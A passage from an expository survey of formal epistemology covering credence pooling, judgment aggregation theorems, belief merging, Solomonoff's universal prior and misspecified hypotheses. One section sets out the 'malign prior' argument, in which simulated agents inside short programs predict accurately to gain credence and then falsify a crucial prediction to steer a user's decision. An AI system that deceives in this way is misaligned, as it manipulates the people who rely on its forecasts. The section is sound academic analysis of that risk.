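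The same holds for evidence that makes some worlds less likely without excluding them, provided the members agree on how probable the evidence is in each world. Conditioning multiplies each member's credence in world s by that probability, L(s), and then rescales. Pooling combines these factors into L(s) raised to the sum of the weights. The weights sum to 1, so the group also multiplies by L(s) once; if they summed to 2, it would count the evidence twice.

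Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, no other formula has this property. Albert Madansky (1964) had named it "external Bayesianity". In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish later described every rule that has it.

### What logarithmic pooling costs

In a logarithmic pool, if 99 people give a world probability 0.9 and one gives it 0, the group gives it 0, and no later conditioning can raise that probability. Tiny credences have almost the same effect. On a yes/no question where one person has credence 0.9 and another has one in a million, the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 0.003, while the average gives 0.45.

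The result also depends on how finely the group divides the worlds. If Ana and Ben treat Worlds 2 and 3 as a single world, "not World 1", their credences in World 1 are still 0.6 and 0.2, but the pooled credence is 0.38 instead of 0.41. Splitting an event lowers its pooled credence whenever the members disagree about the relative likelihood of its parts.

In a large space, this effect can overwhelm everything else. Suppose two people both have credence 0.5 in rain. They also consider five unrelated yes/no questions about what will happen if it rains, and for each question one person has credence 0.9 in "yes" and the other has 0.1. They consider no such questions about dry weather. Under logarithmic pooling with equal weights, each question multiplies the pooled weight of rain by 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so the group's credence in rain falls to 0.07. Whoever chooses the questions could lower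 it further by adding more on which the two disagree. Linear pooling leaves it at 0.5 because it satisfies McConway's independence condition, which in effect requires that dividing possibilities in this way make no difference. With three or more worlds, a pooling rule can be both linear and logarithmic only if it copies one member's credences and ignores everyone else's.

Neither rule accounts for whether the members have seen the same evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' Bayesian evidence, which makes sense if the evidence is shared. But suppose two people start at 0.5 and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their credence to 0.8. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and have credence 0.94. Both pools give 0.8. The final credences alone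 don't show whether the evidence was shared, though reasoners who can exchange messages may be able to find out.

Groups that prefer averaging can instead limit the evidence they learn from. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear pooling commutes with conditioning when the group learns only propositions to which all members already give the same credence. For example, suppose three people all have credence 0.7 that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions. Their credences that this is true and that the country needs new immigration policies are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. When they learn that the strain is real, each divides this second credence by 0.7, so averaging before or after gives the same result. They still agree on the other shared propositions, so they can repeat the process when they learn one of those. The restriction is severe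 because the guarantee doesn't cover evidence whose probability the members dispute.

Averaging also extends to infinitely many reasoners or events. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, start from comparisons such as "A is at least as likely as B". They let reasoners leave some pairs uncompared, or treat an event as possible but less likely than any positive number, such as a random point on a sphere landing exactly on the equator. Their basic condition is that if every reasoner finds two events equally likely, so does the group. They also assume that between any two events there are others at every intermediate level of likelihood, in all the reasoners' views at once. The group's comparisons then come from a linear function of the individual ones. With infinitely many reasoners, this function need not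 be a weighted sum of the individual views. The assumption about intermediate levels excludes finite spaces, so the theorem doesn't cover the basketball tournament, which has finitely many outcomes.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Outright beliefs are harder to combine than credences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on three propositions.

| | It will rain | If it rains, the ferry will be late | The ferry will be late |
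|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's beliefs are consistent, but the majority's are not. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule takes any combination of consistent individual answers as input, treats all members alike, and decides each proposition by the same function of the votes on it. Then on an agenda connected like this one, it can't always return a complete and consistent set of answers. If we also assume that extra votes never count against a proposition, then with an odd number of voters the rule can only be majority voting, because it has to accept either a proposition or its negation. The table shows that majority voting fails.

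Dietrich and List point out in their 2017 paper that the conditions that lead to averaging for credences lead to dictatorship for yes/no judgments, where the group must always copy the same member. The intuition is easier to see if we code yes as 1 and no as 0. A weighted average of such votes is usually a fraction, which can be a credence but not a yes/no judgment. The average is guaranteed to be 0 or 1 only if one person has all the weight.

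Letting members report credences and requiring outright beliefs only from the group doesn't help either. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, assume that the group decides each proposition separately, accepts everything that follows from what it accepts, and respects unanimous certainty that a proposition is true or that it is false. On richly connected agendas, the only rules that meet these conditions are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup has credence 1 in it. If the rule also treats all members alike, that subgroup is the whole group. The group would then not believe a claim to which every member gives credence 0.999. This is a harsher version of the lottery paradox, since the group avoids contradiction by believing only propositions that every member is certain of.

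### Estimates and the median rule

The problem extends beyond yes/no questions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must be the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
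| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median output per worker times the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too. Median credences can also be inconsistent. If three people each give a different world 0.8 and the other two worlds 0.1, the median credence in every world is 0.1, so the medians add up to 0.3 instead of 1.

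Their theorem covers any agenda on which three or more answers can conflict even though any smaller part of them is consistent. No rule meets all six of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent answers.
- Its own answers are always consistent.
- It treats all members alike.
- When the group splits into two camps, each behind one full set of answers, which camp wins doesn't depend on which answers it holds.
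- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- If a member switches to the group's full set of answers, the group's answers stay the same.

Dietrich and List defend the last two conditions as necessary to prevent manipulation. Without that argument, these conditions would look the easiest to give up, because the group's estimate of GDP could reasonably depend on what its members think about the workforce. Manipulation is possible under averaging, where someone who believes 0.6 and sees the group heading for 0.5 can report 0.9 to pull the result up. Under the median rule, nobody can move the group's answer towards their own by misreporting. But any rule that prevents manipulation must satisfy the last two conditions, so the theorem also implies that no such rule can satisfy the first four.

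The median rule is sure to give consistent answers in one special case, when the members can be lined up so that each gives estimates at least as high as the previous person's on every question. The person in the middle then supplies every median, so the group adopts that person's answers, which are consistent.

### Premises and distances

A group can also guarantee consistency by not deciding every question separately. Under a premise-based rule, it votes only on some propositions and derives the rest. If Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on whether it will rain and whether the ferry will be late if it rains, they accept both and conclude that the ferry will be late, although two of them think it won't be. The outcome also depends on which questions count as premises. If the economists take medians for output per worker and the number of workers, their estimate of output per worker is €106,000. If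 they take medians for GDP and the number of workers instead, it is about €111,500. In a system of interacting variables, such as the climate, there may be no good reason to prefer one choice of premises over another.

Computer scientists developed belief merging to combine databases that contradict each other. A merging operator takes several belief sets and a list of constraints and returns one belief set that satisfies the constraints. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published the standard postulates in 2002. Under one of them, if the belief sets are jointly consistent with the constraints, the operator must combine them all without dropping any beliefs. When there is only one belief set, merging reduces to AGM revision, with the constraints as the new information.

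The best-known operators choose the worlds closest to the members' beliefs overall. Suppose we read "if it rains, the ferry will be late" as "it will be dry or the ferry will be late". Then Ana believes "rain, late", Ben believes "rain, on time" and Cleo believes "dry, on time". If the distance between two worlds is the number of questions on which they differ, and the questions are whether it rains and whether the ferry is late, then "rain, on time" has a total distance of 2 from the members' worlds, and every other world has at least 3. The merged group therefore expects rain and a punctual ferry, and rejects the conditional. But if the conditional counts as a third question, the worlds of all three members tie at 4, so merging, like logarithmic pooling, depends on how we describe the possibilities.

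The merged belief also depends on how we combine the distances. Suppose four people believe "rain, late" and a fifth believes "dry, on time". Minimising the total distance gives "rain, late". Minimising the largest distance gives "rain, on time" and "dry, late", each of which is one step from everybody's belief. The group then believes that either it will rain or the ferry will be late, but not both, which all five members reject.

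A single reasoner can face a version of the voting problem. AGM revision needs one ordering of worlds by plausibility, but a system may have only several partial orderings, based for instance on how recent its information is and how reliable the sources are. In 1991 the computer scientist Jon Doyle, working partly with Michael Wellman, applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to this case. No general method of combining the orderings can meet all four of these conditions: it follows the orderings wherever they all agree, it compares two options only by how the orderings compare those two, it settles every pair that at least one ordering ranks, and it doesn't let any one ordering always prevail.

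### Revising before or after the vote

The problem of order that Ana and Ben had with averaging also arises with outright beliefs. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, ask whether a group can get the same result by revising its members' beliefs before voting as by voting first and then revising the outcome. In their example, adapted to the ferry, the members learn that it will rain and change as few other answers as possible. In a tie, they give up their answer about the ferry before their answer about the conditional.

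| | Rain, before | If rain then late, before | Late, before | Rain, after | If rain then late, after | Late, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Here the conditional can be false even if it stays dry. If the members revise first, the majority expects a late ferry. If they vote first, the group starts with three noes, changes only its answer about rain, and expects the ferry to be on time. The difference comes from Ben, who accepts the conditional and so concludes from the rain that the ferry will be late. His belief in the conditional is lost in the initial vote because only a minority holds it. Three people who all answered no to everything would have produced the same majority answers, but none of them would expect a late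 ferry after the news. Revising the majority's answers gives the same result for both groups.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that a reasoner accepts what it learns, changes nothing if it had already accepted that information, and moves from complete, consistent answers to complete, consistent answers. The aggregation rule must work for every combination of such answers, must not always give the same result, and must use the same function of the votes for every proposition. Extra support must never overturn an accepted proposition, and no fixed subgroup may decide everything by unanimity. If three or more propositions on the agenda can conflict as in the ferry example, no such rule gives the same result whether revision comes before or after aggregation, under any such method of revision.

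This impossibility holds even if the group's beliefs are allowed to be inconsistent. It matters in practice because anyone who controls when the news arrives or when the group votes can influence the outcome. Dietrich and List drop the conditions one at a time and find that most of the rules this allows are contrived, such as a rule that accepts every proposition and its negation. The main exception is restricting the members' opinions, for example to those that fit a common left-to-right order.

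Their most practical solution relaxes several conditions at once. The group votes only on premises and derives everything else. Members likewise revise their premises first and then work out the consequences. The order of voting and revising then no longer matters. In the example, where the premises are rain and the conditional, the group accepts rain, rejects the conditional and takes no view on the ferry either way.

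The drawback is that news about anything other than a premise may have no effect. If the harbour reports that the ferry is late, a member who revises this way may leave both premises unchanged and so never come to believe the report. Such a reasoner can't learn causes from their effects, which is much of what we want belief revision to do.

### How often trouble arises

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single combination of opinions that leads to a contradiction, so we can't use it to work out how often groups contradict themselves. Suppose people vote on A, B and "A and B", and each person is independently and equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of answers. With three voters, the majority answers are inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. In very large groups the figure approaches 25%, because majorities accept both A and B in about a quarter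 of cases but almost never accept "A and B".

A group might accept a rule that rarely fails. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) examines whether any rules are almost consistent and almost independent without being close to one that is exactly both. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) shows that the answer is no for "A and B". A rule whose judgement on "A and B" usually matches its judgements on A and on B must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same answer.

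Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, report a more encouraging figure for a different kind of group. Each agent starts with a random non-empty set of worlds that it considers possible. It then compares itself with the agents whose sets are similar enough to its own. It keeps a world if more than half of this group, including itself, consider it possible, and drops it if fewer than half do. In a tie it doesn't change its mind. An agent becomes inconsistent if it has no worlds left. This can happen when three agents are each certain of a different world, since at least two of them reject each world. The table gives the highest probabilities of inconsistency over all the group sizes and similarity limits they examined.

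| | Two yes/no questions (4 worlds) | Three yes/no questions (8 worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| A given agent becomes inconsistent | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| At least one agent becomes inconsistent | 6.4% | 16.9% |

This is compatible with the theorems, which prove only that at least one combination of opinions leads to inconsistency. With two questions, three agents and the strictest similarity limit that still allows inconsistency, 24 of the 3,375 possible combinations lead to it.

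Wenmackers and colleagues conclude that adding questions can make each agent's risk of becoming inconsistent as small as one likes. Their calculations go only as far as three questions, but the trend makes sense for random opinions, because an agent becomes inconsistent only if it drops every world, and that gets less likely as the number of worlds grows. The trend depends on the agents being undecided, as they are when a random opinion leaves about half the worlds open. Adding questions increases the risk for agents who are each certain of one world chosen at random. If three such agents all take account of each other, they become inconsistent 37.5% of the time with four worlds and 66% of the time with eight.

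Real opinions aren't random, and we hope they tend towards the truth. Dietrich and List (2026) prove that this tendency can make a group's median judgments consistent. They assume that members judge independently and are equally competent. They also assume that, on every question, each member is more likely than not to avoid overestimating the true value, and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. As the group grows, the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 on every question. Inconsistency disappears in the limit because the true values are consistent with each other.

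Requiring each member to be more likely right than wrong on every question is demanding. Suppose A and B are both true, and each member has an independent 60% chance of accepting each. Each member then has only a 36% chance of accepting "A and B". As the group grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to contradict itself by accepting A, accepting B and rejecting "A and B". For a conjunction of ten true claims, a member needs a chance above 93% of being right about each claim to have a better than even chance of being right about the conjunction.

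Judgments also usually aren't independent, since people share evidence and influence each other. Dietrich and List therefore also prove a weaker theorem that allows some situations to mislead most members, as long as equally helpful situations are more likely. Under this theorem, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 1. In *How groups make good decisions* (2026), a news article from LMU, his university in Munich, List says the work also applies to AI systems in which several agents combine information. Under the theorem, if all the agents rely on the same misleading source, adding more of them won't correct the error.

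## Infinite spaces: universal priors and proofs that they cannot be computed

Conditioning and pooling both need credences to start from. A reasoner with no reason to prefer any world on a finite list can give each one the same credence. This doesn't work for an infinite list, such as the future days on which the next big earthquake could strike, because equal credences cannot add up to 1.

### What equal credence costs

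The argument against giving every day a credence of zero assumes countable additivity. Under this rule, the credence that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events will occur is the sum of the credences in each. De Finetti rejected the rule and required additivity only for finitely many events. A reasoner who follows him can give every day a credence of zero and still be certain that the earthquake will come.

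Such a reasoner considers zero a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the earthquake strikes on day 1, and likewise for every later day. A bettor who takes one ticket for each day pays nothing and is sure to collect 1 euro. The reasoner also has a problem with learning, which arises even if nobody can make infinitely many bets. Suppose a northern and a southern fault will each produce one earthquake, and the reasoner treats all days alike for both and regards the two as independent. It has credence 1/2 that the southern earthquake will come later. It then learns that the northern one will strike on day 5,000. It gives credence 0 to the southern earthquake striking within the first 5,000 days, so it is now certain that the southern one will come later. Learning of any other day would have had the same effect, so the reasoner can predict that its credence will rise from 1/2 to 1, which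 violates the martingale property. The proof of that property sums over the possible pieces of evidence, and when there are infinitely many, the sum needs countable additivity.

A reasoner could instead keep countable additivity and give some days positive credence and others zero. But it could then never learn by conditioning that the earthquake will strike on a day to which it gave zero credence.

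With a continuum of worlds, some must have zero credence. At most ten worlds can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so the worlds with positive credence always fit on a list. Infinite sequences of 0s and 1s form such a continuum, and we can encode almost any stream of observations as one of them. If we treat these sequences alike, we give each of the 2^n possible openings of length n a credence of 2^−n. This prior is coherent and countably additive, but a reasoner who uses it learns nothing from past bits about future ones. Even after a million 0s, its credence that the next bit is 0 is still 1/2, because both continuations started with the same credence.

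### Programs as hypotheses

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving more credence to sequences that short computer programs can produce. Choose a universal machine, which can run any program. It reads bits from an input tape and writes bits to an output tape, without ever erasing any. The universal prior of a finite sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x and which contains no unnecessary bits at the end. No such program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. We can think of M(x) as the chance that the machine will write x if we feed it coin flips.

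*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Suppose they take 20 and 30 bits on some machine. Their weights are then 2^−20, about one in a million, and 2^−30, about one in a billion. Both programs start by printing ten zeros. If there were no other programs, the odds after those zeros would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, so the credence that the next bit is 0 would be about 0.999. If the next bit is 1, conditioning rules out the shorter program and gives the longer one all the credence.

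A program can also use the rest of its input as a source of randomness, for instance to imitate a biased coin. The universal prior therefore covers every computable probability distribution over sequences. Take any such distribution μ, and let k be the length of the shortest instruction that makes the universal machine imitate a machine that generates μ. Any input that makes the imitated machine write x also makes the universal machine write x, if we put the k-bit instruction in front. The extra bits multiply the input's weight by 2^−k. Adding up over all such inputs gives

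M(x) ≥ 2^−k × μ(x)

for every x. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, derives a limit on prediction errors from this property, which mathematicians call dominance. Suppose we charge a forecaster −log₂ of the credence it gave to each bit that occurs. These penalties add up to −log₂ of its credence in the whole sequence, so the universal prior's total penalty is never more than k bits above that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start.

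A similar bound holds for squared errors. Let mₜ be the universal prior's credence that bit t is 1, and let qₜ be the true probability given the earlier bits. If the true source is computable, then

Σ E[(mₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ k × (ln 2)/2,

where E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits the first such estimate to Solomonoff. The proof, which *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) outlines, uses an inequality by Pinsker to show that each squared error costs a minimum amount of logarithmic penalty, and the total penalty is limited to k bits.

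For a source with k = 30, the bound is about 10.4. The squared gap (mₜ − qₜ)² is the expected Brier penalty beyond that of a forecaster who states the true probability. So over an infinite sequence, the universal prior's expected total excess penalty is at most about 10.4, and the expected number of bits on which its credence is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,040. The bound doesn't limit when those errors occur.

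### Approaching the prior from below

To estimate M(x), a computer can run all programs side by side, giving each more and more steps, and add a program's weight to a running total when its output begins with x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But a program that hasn't printed x yet might still do so later, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever finish. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that this procedure gives better and better lower bounds on M(x), but no way to compute how close they are.

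Predictions are harder to approximate because they depend on ratios. Suppose the search has found programs that continue the observed sequence with 0, with a total weight of 0.010, and programs that continue it with 1, with a total weight of 0.002. The credence in 0 is then 0.83. If the search later finds another 0.010 of weight for 1, the credence in 0 falls to 0.45, and further discoveries could move it either way. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that no algorithm can approximate these predictions from below. An algorithm can only produce guesses that eventually settle, with no sign of when they have settled.

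The universal prior is also incoherent. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x) can exceed the combined credence in x's two continuations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can filter out all these programs. We could read the missing credence as the chance that the sequence ends, or rescale the credences so that they add up. But the rescaled prior can't be approximated from below. If the credences in all sequences of a given length sum to 1, lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the remaining one. Lower bounds that approach the true values would then let us compute the prior, so an uncomputable prior can have such bounds only if it leaves some credence missing.

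### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable prior can learn every computable pattern, as part of a critique of Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. For any computable rule that turns past bits into a credence that the next bit is 1, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, writing 1 when the credence is below one half and 0 otherwise. The rule never gives the actual next bit a credence above one half. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the rule and reversing its predictions.

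For example, after n bits, of which j were 1s, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a credence of (j + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. We can build a sequence by always writing the bit that the rule considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The credence in a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It then falls to 1/3, so we write 1, returns to 1/2, so we write 0, and falls to 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence keeps alternating, and Laplace's rule never predicts it better than a coin toss would. A more sophisticated computable rule could learn to alternate, but it would do no better than a coin toss on some other computable sequence.

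An average over all computable predictors would learn every computable pattern, but by Putnam's argument that average can't be computable. This is because no algorithm can list all the predictors that always give an answer while leaving out programs that sometimes run for ever. Solomonoff's prior includes those programs, which makes a universal prior possible but also makes its predictions uncomputable. Sterkenburg shows that a version of Putnam's argument still applies when predictors need only be computable in the limit. The same happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

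These proofs do not show how often a good computable predictor would fail in practice. An opponent with a copy of a forecaster's program could generate a sequence that defeats it, but there is no obvious reason to expect the weather to follow such a sequence.

### A language rich enough for science

Scientists also need credences in general laws, which usually involve mathematics. Putnam wanted a logic of induction to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities that are accessible to the reasoner. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show how these demands conflict in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They take the language of arithmetic as the minimum for science and computability as the ideal of accessibility.

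They start from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. Its language combines arithmetic with statements about observations, such as "the ferry is late on day n". Credences follow three rules:

- A sentence has credence 1 if it is true whatever the observations turn out to be. Since the framework fixes the meaning of arithmetic, this covers every truth about whole numbers.
- If two sentences can't both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences.
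- The credence in "the ferry is late on some day" is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that it is late on at least one of the first n days.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no credences of this kind are arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic specifies them. This is much stronger than uncomputability. For example, a formula can specify which programs eventually halt, but no computer can work this out for every program.

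The proof begins by giving every sentence a code number. Suppose a formula specified the credences. We could then write another formula that applies to a number exactly when the sentence with that number has credence 1. In pure arithmetic, true sentences have credence 1 and false ones have credence 0, so this formula would pick out exactly the truths of arithmetic. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do this. If one could, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not apply to that sentence's code number, so the sentence would be true if and only if it was not true.

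Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and proposed requiring definability only for credences in combinations of particular observations, such as "the ferry is late on day 3 but not on day 5", because these credences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language, since the definable part then leaves out general laws and almost all of arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues show that requiring credence 1 only for what the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the limit rule would still force every truth of arithmetic to have credence 1. The axioms can prove or refute any simple calculation, so true ones already have credence 1 and false ones have credence 0. If "some number has property F" is true, at least one instance is true and has credence 1, so the limit is 1. If it is false, every instance has credence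 0 and so does the limit. Repeating this argument covers sentences with more layers of "some" and "every".

Their weaker framework therefore drops the limit rule as well. It gives credence 1 to whatever the axioms prove, and when the axioms prove that two sentences exclude each other, it gives their disjunction the sum of their credences. Definable credences of this kind exist. One procedure for constructing them goes through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and all others get 0. Repeating this with different assumed observations and averaging the results gives credences between 0 and 1, which conditioning can change.

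These credences are still not computable. A computer can accept a sentence provisionally and change its answer if it finds a refutation, but it may never be able to rule out another change. No other credences in this framework are computable either. If some were, a program could go through all sentences and choose "true" or "false" for each, keeping the credence that all its answers so far are true above zero. The answers would be consistent with the axioms and settle every question of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can do this.

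Dropping the limit rule also brings back the earthquake problem. A reasoner can be certain that the earthquake will strike on some day while giving credence 0 to each particular day. No proof can derive a contradiction from these credences, because a proof can use only finitely many premises. Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring weaker demands, such as requiring certainty in B only after the reasoner has learned both A and that A implies B. Logical induction, discussed later, lets credences become coherent gradually.

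### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. On the machine in Neth's example, the program for printing only zeros was 10 bits shorter than the program for printing ten zeros and then ones. Another universal machine could have a built-in instruction for the second pattern, making its program 10 bits shorter than the first. After ten zeros, the credence in another zero would then be 0.001 instead of 0.999. The choice of machine therefore determines which pattern to expect, which the prior was supposed to do.

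Defenders of the prior reply that any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator takes c bits, it adds at most c bits to any program, so the weights can't fall by a factor of more than 2^c. With enough evidence, differences of this size stop mattering. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that the universal prior succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine. But a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10^30, and Young notes that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bound as large as one likes, so the reply doesn't help someone who has to predict the next bit from the evidence available now.

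Neth points out that even this long-run reply fails for computable approximations. Universal priors converge, with credence 1, because none of them gives credence 0 to anything that has positive credence under another. But each computable prior gives credence 0 to the sequence that Putnam's method builds against it, and another computable prior may give that sequence positive credence. If so, a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that the reasoner who gives the sequence positive credence must also give some credence to the possibility that shared evidence will drive the two reasoners towards maximal disagreement. We could avoid this by using only approximations that give credence 0 to the same possibilities, but they would then all rule out the same computable patterns from the start.

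Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal prior, given a suitable choice of machine and cut-offs. The advice to approximate the prior therefore rules out no computable predictor, and choosing a good approximation requires assumptions about the world that aren't part of the theory.

### Reasoners inside short programs

A program's weight in the universal prior depends on its length but not on how long it takes to run. A very short program can therefore have a large weight even if it simulates an entire universe, perhaps one with intelligent inhabitants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could manipulate the prior's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

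Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a camera will record, and will base an important decision on the prediction. One program that predicts the recordings simulates our universe and picks out the camera, which takes many bits to specify among everything in the universe. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out that people elsewhere use the prior to make decisions. They simulate those people and control the part of their own universe that the program prints, so that its output matches the camera's recordings and the program gains credence. When the decision comes, they change the output, and the false prediction leads the user to do what the inhabitants want.

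The second program could be shorter because its inhabitants find the camera themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent life and a way to read bits from it. The inhabitants could also concentrate on the users they most want to influence. In Xu's rough estimate, they might target one in a million to one in a billion universes and one in a thousand decisions, which would save about 30 to 40 bits. Each 10-bit reduction in the length of their program multiplies its weight relative to the honest program by 1,024.

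The error bound allows a universal prior to give the actual outcome a credence of only 0.001 at the crucial moment. If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the prior's total logarithmic penalty can exceed that of a perfectly informed forecaster by up to 1,000 bits, and this error adds only about 10 bits to the penalty.

Xu argues that a program that predicts accurately and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts accurately, because it contains only the laws of the simulated universe and no instruction to cheat. The cheating follows from what the universe's inhabitants want.

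A more serious objection is that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program prints. In the discussion under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic argues that they could only guess. Christiano replies that they could send the same message through many possible channels at once. He also thinks a rule for printing bits is much more likely to pick up such a message than to pick up the recordings of one ordinary camera.

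In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before because the universal prior does not treat the predictor as part of the world it predicts. Under this prior, it is therefore surprising that the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner, which may favour universes whose inhabitants seek out reasoners. But the argument requires a simple universe where intelligent life evolves fairly early, has enormous computing power and cares about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. Nobody can run the prior to check, so the dispute rests on guesses about the lengths of unwritten programs.

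### Cutting the search short

The proofs rule out a computable method that learns every computable pattern, but a method could be useful even if it learned far fewer. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes one that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. This makes the prior computable, and the error bound still holds relative to any predictor within the limits. Putnam's construction also yields a sequence that defeats this method, but no program within the limits can generate that sequence, because otherwise the error bound would be false.

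Systems that people use may have a similar preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions with short descriptions, and saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg considers the finding potentially significant but sees little use in comparing it with a universal prior. He thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data suit this preference, as they would for any other learning method.

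Limiting the programs' length and running time also creates difficulties. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, too many to check each one as a possible program. A time limit would also exclude most programs that simulate whole universes, including any exact simulation of ours. Another commenter objects that the method would then have to rely on programs that predict well without describing the world correctly, and that some of these might still have aims of their own.

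## When the true possibility is not on the list

A prior restricted to short, fast programs leaves out any program that simulates our world exactly. Almost every list of hypotheses a real reasoner could use has the same gap. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would have an astronomically large number of states, and that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. The world also contains the reasoner, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the reasoner.

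### Small worlds

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms are the standard foundation of Bayesian decision theory, but he didn't mean them for cases where the true possibility is not on the list. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that he thought they belonged only in a "small world" and called any wider use "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts the two proverbs he used to explain the distinction. In a small world you can always "look before you leap", by working out in advance how you would respond to anything you might learn. In a large world you sometimes have to "cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage thought the first proverb couldn't be fully applied even to planning a picnic or playing chess.

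The table of rain, ferry and meeting is a small world only as long as the ferry company stays in business.

### Conditioning without the truth

Conditioning still gives an answer when every hypothesis is false, provided at least one of them gives the evidence a nonzero probability. Suppose a ferry is late on half of all days, at random, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that the chance of a late ferry is 0.3 and that it is 0.8. One late day and one punctual day together have probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the second. After 100 days, 50 of them late, the evidence favours 0.3 by a factor of (0.21/0.16)^50, or about 800,000. The reasoner is now almost certain that the chance is 0.3, which is false, and its forecasts are badly calibrated because the ferry is late half the time.

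The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under some regularity conditions, credence concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to the truth. Distance here is the expected extra logarithmic penalty for forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the truth. If several hypotheses are equally close, credence may not settle on any of them. Suppose the true chance of a late day is 0.5 and the list contains only 0.3 and 0.7. Each late day multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3, and each punctual day divides them by 7/3. After 100 days, a surplus of 10 late or punctual days is typical, which gives odds of almost 5,000 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. But the surplus keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the reasoner will swing between near-certainty in 0.3 and near-certainty in 0.7 forever.

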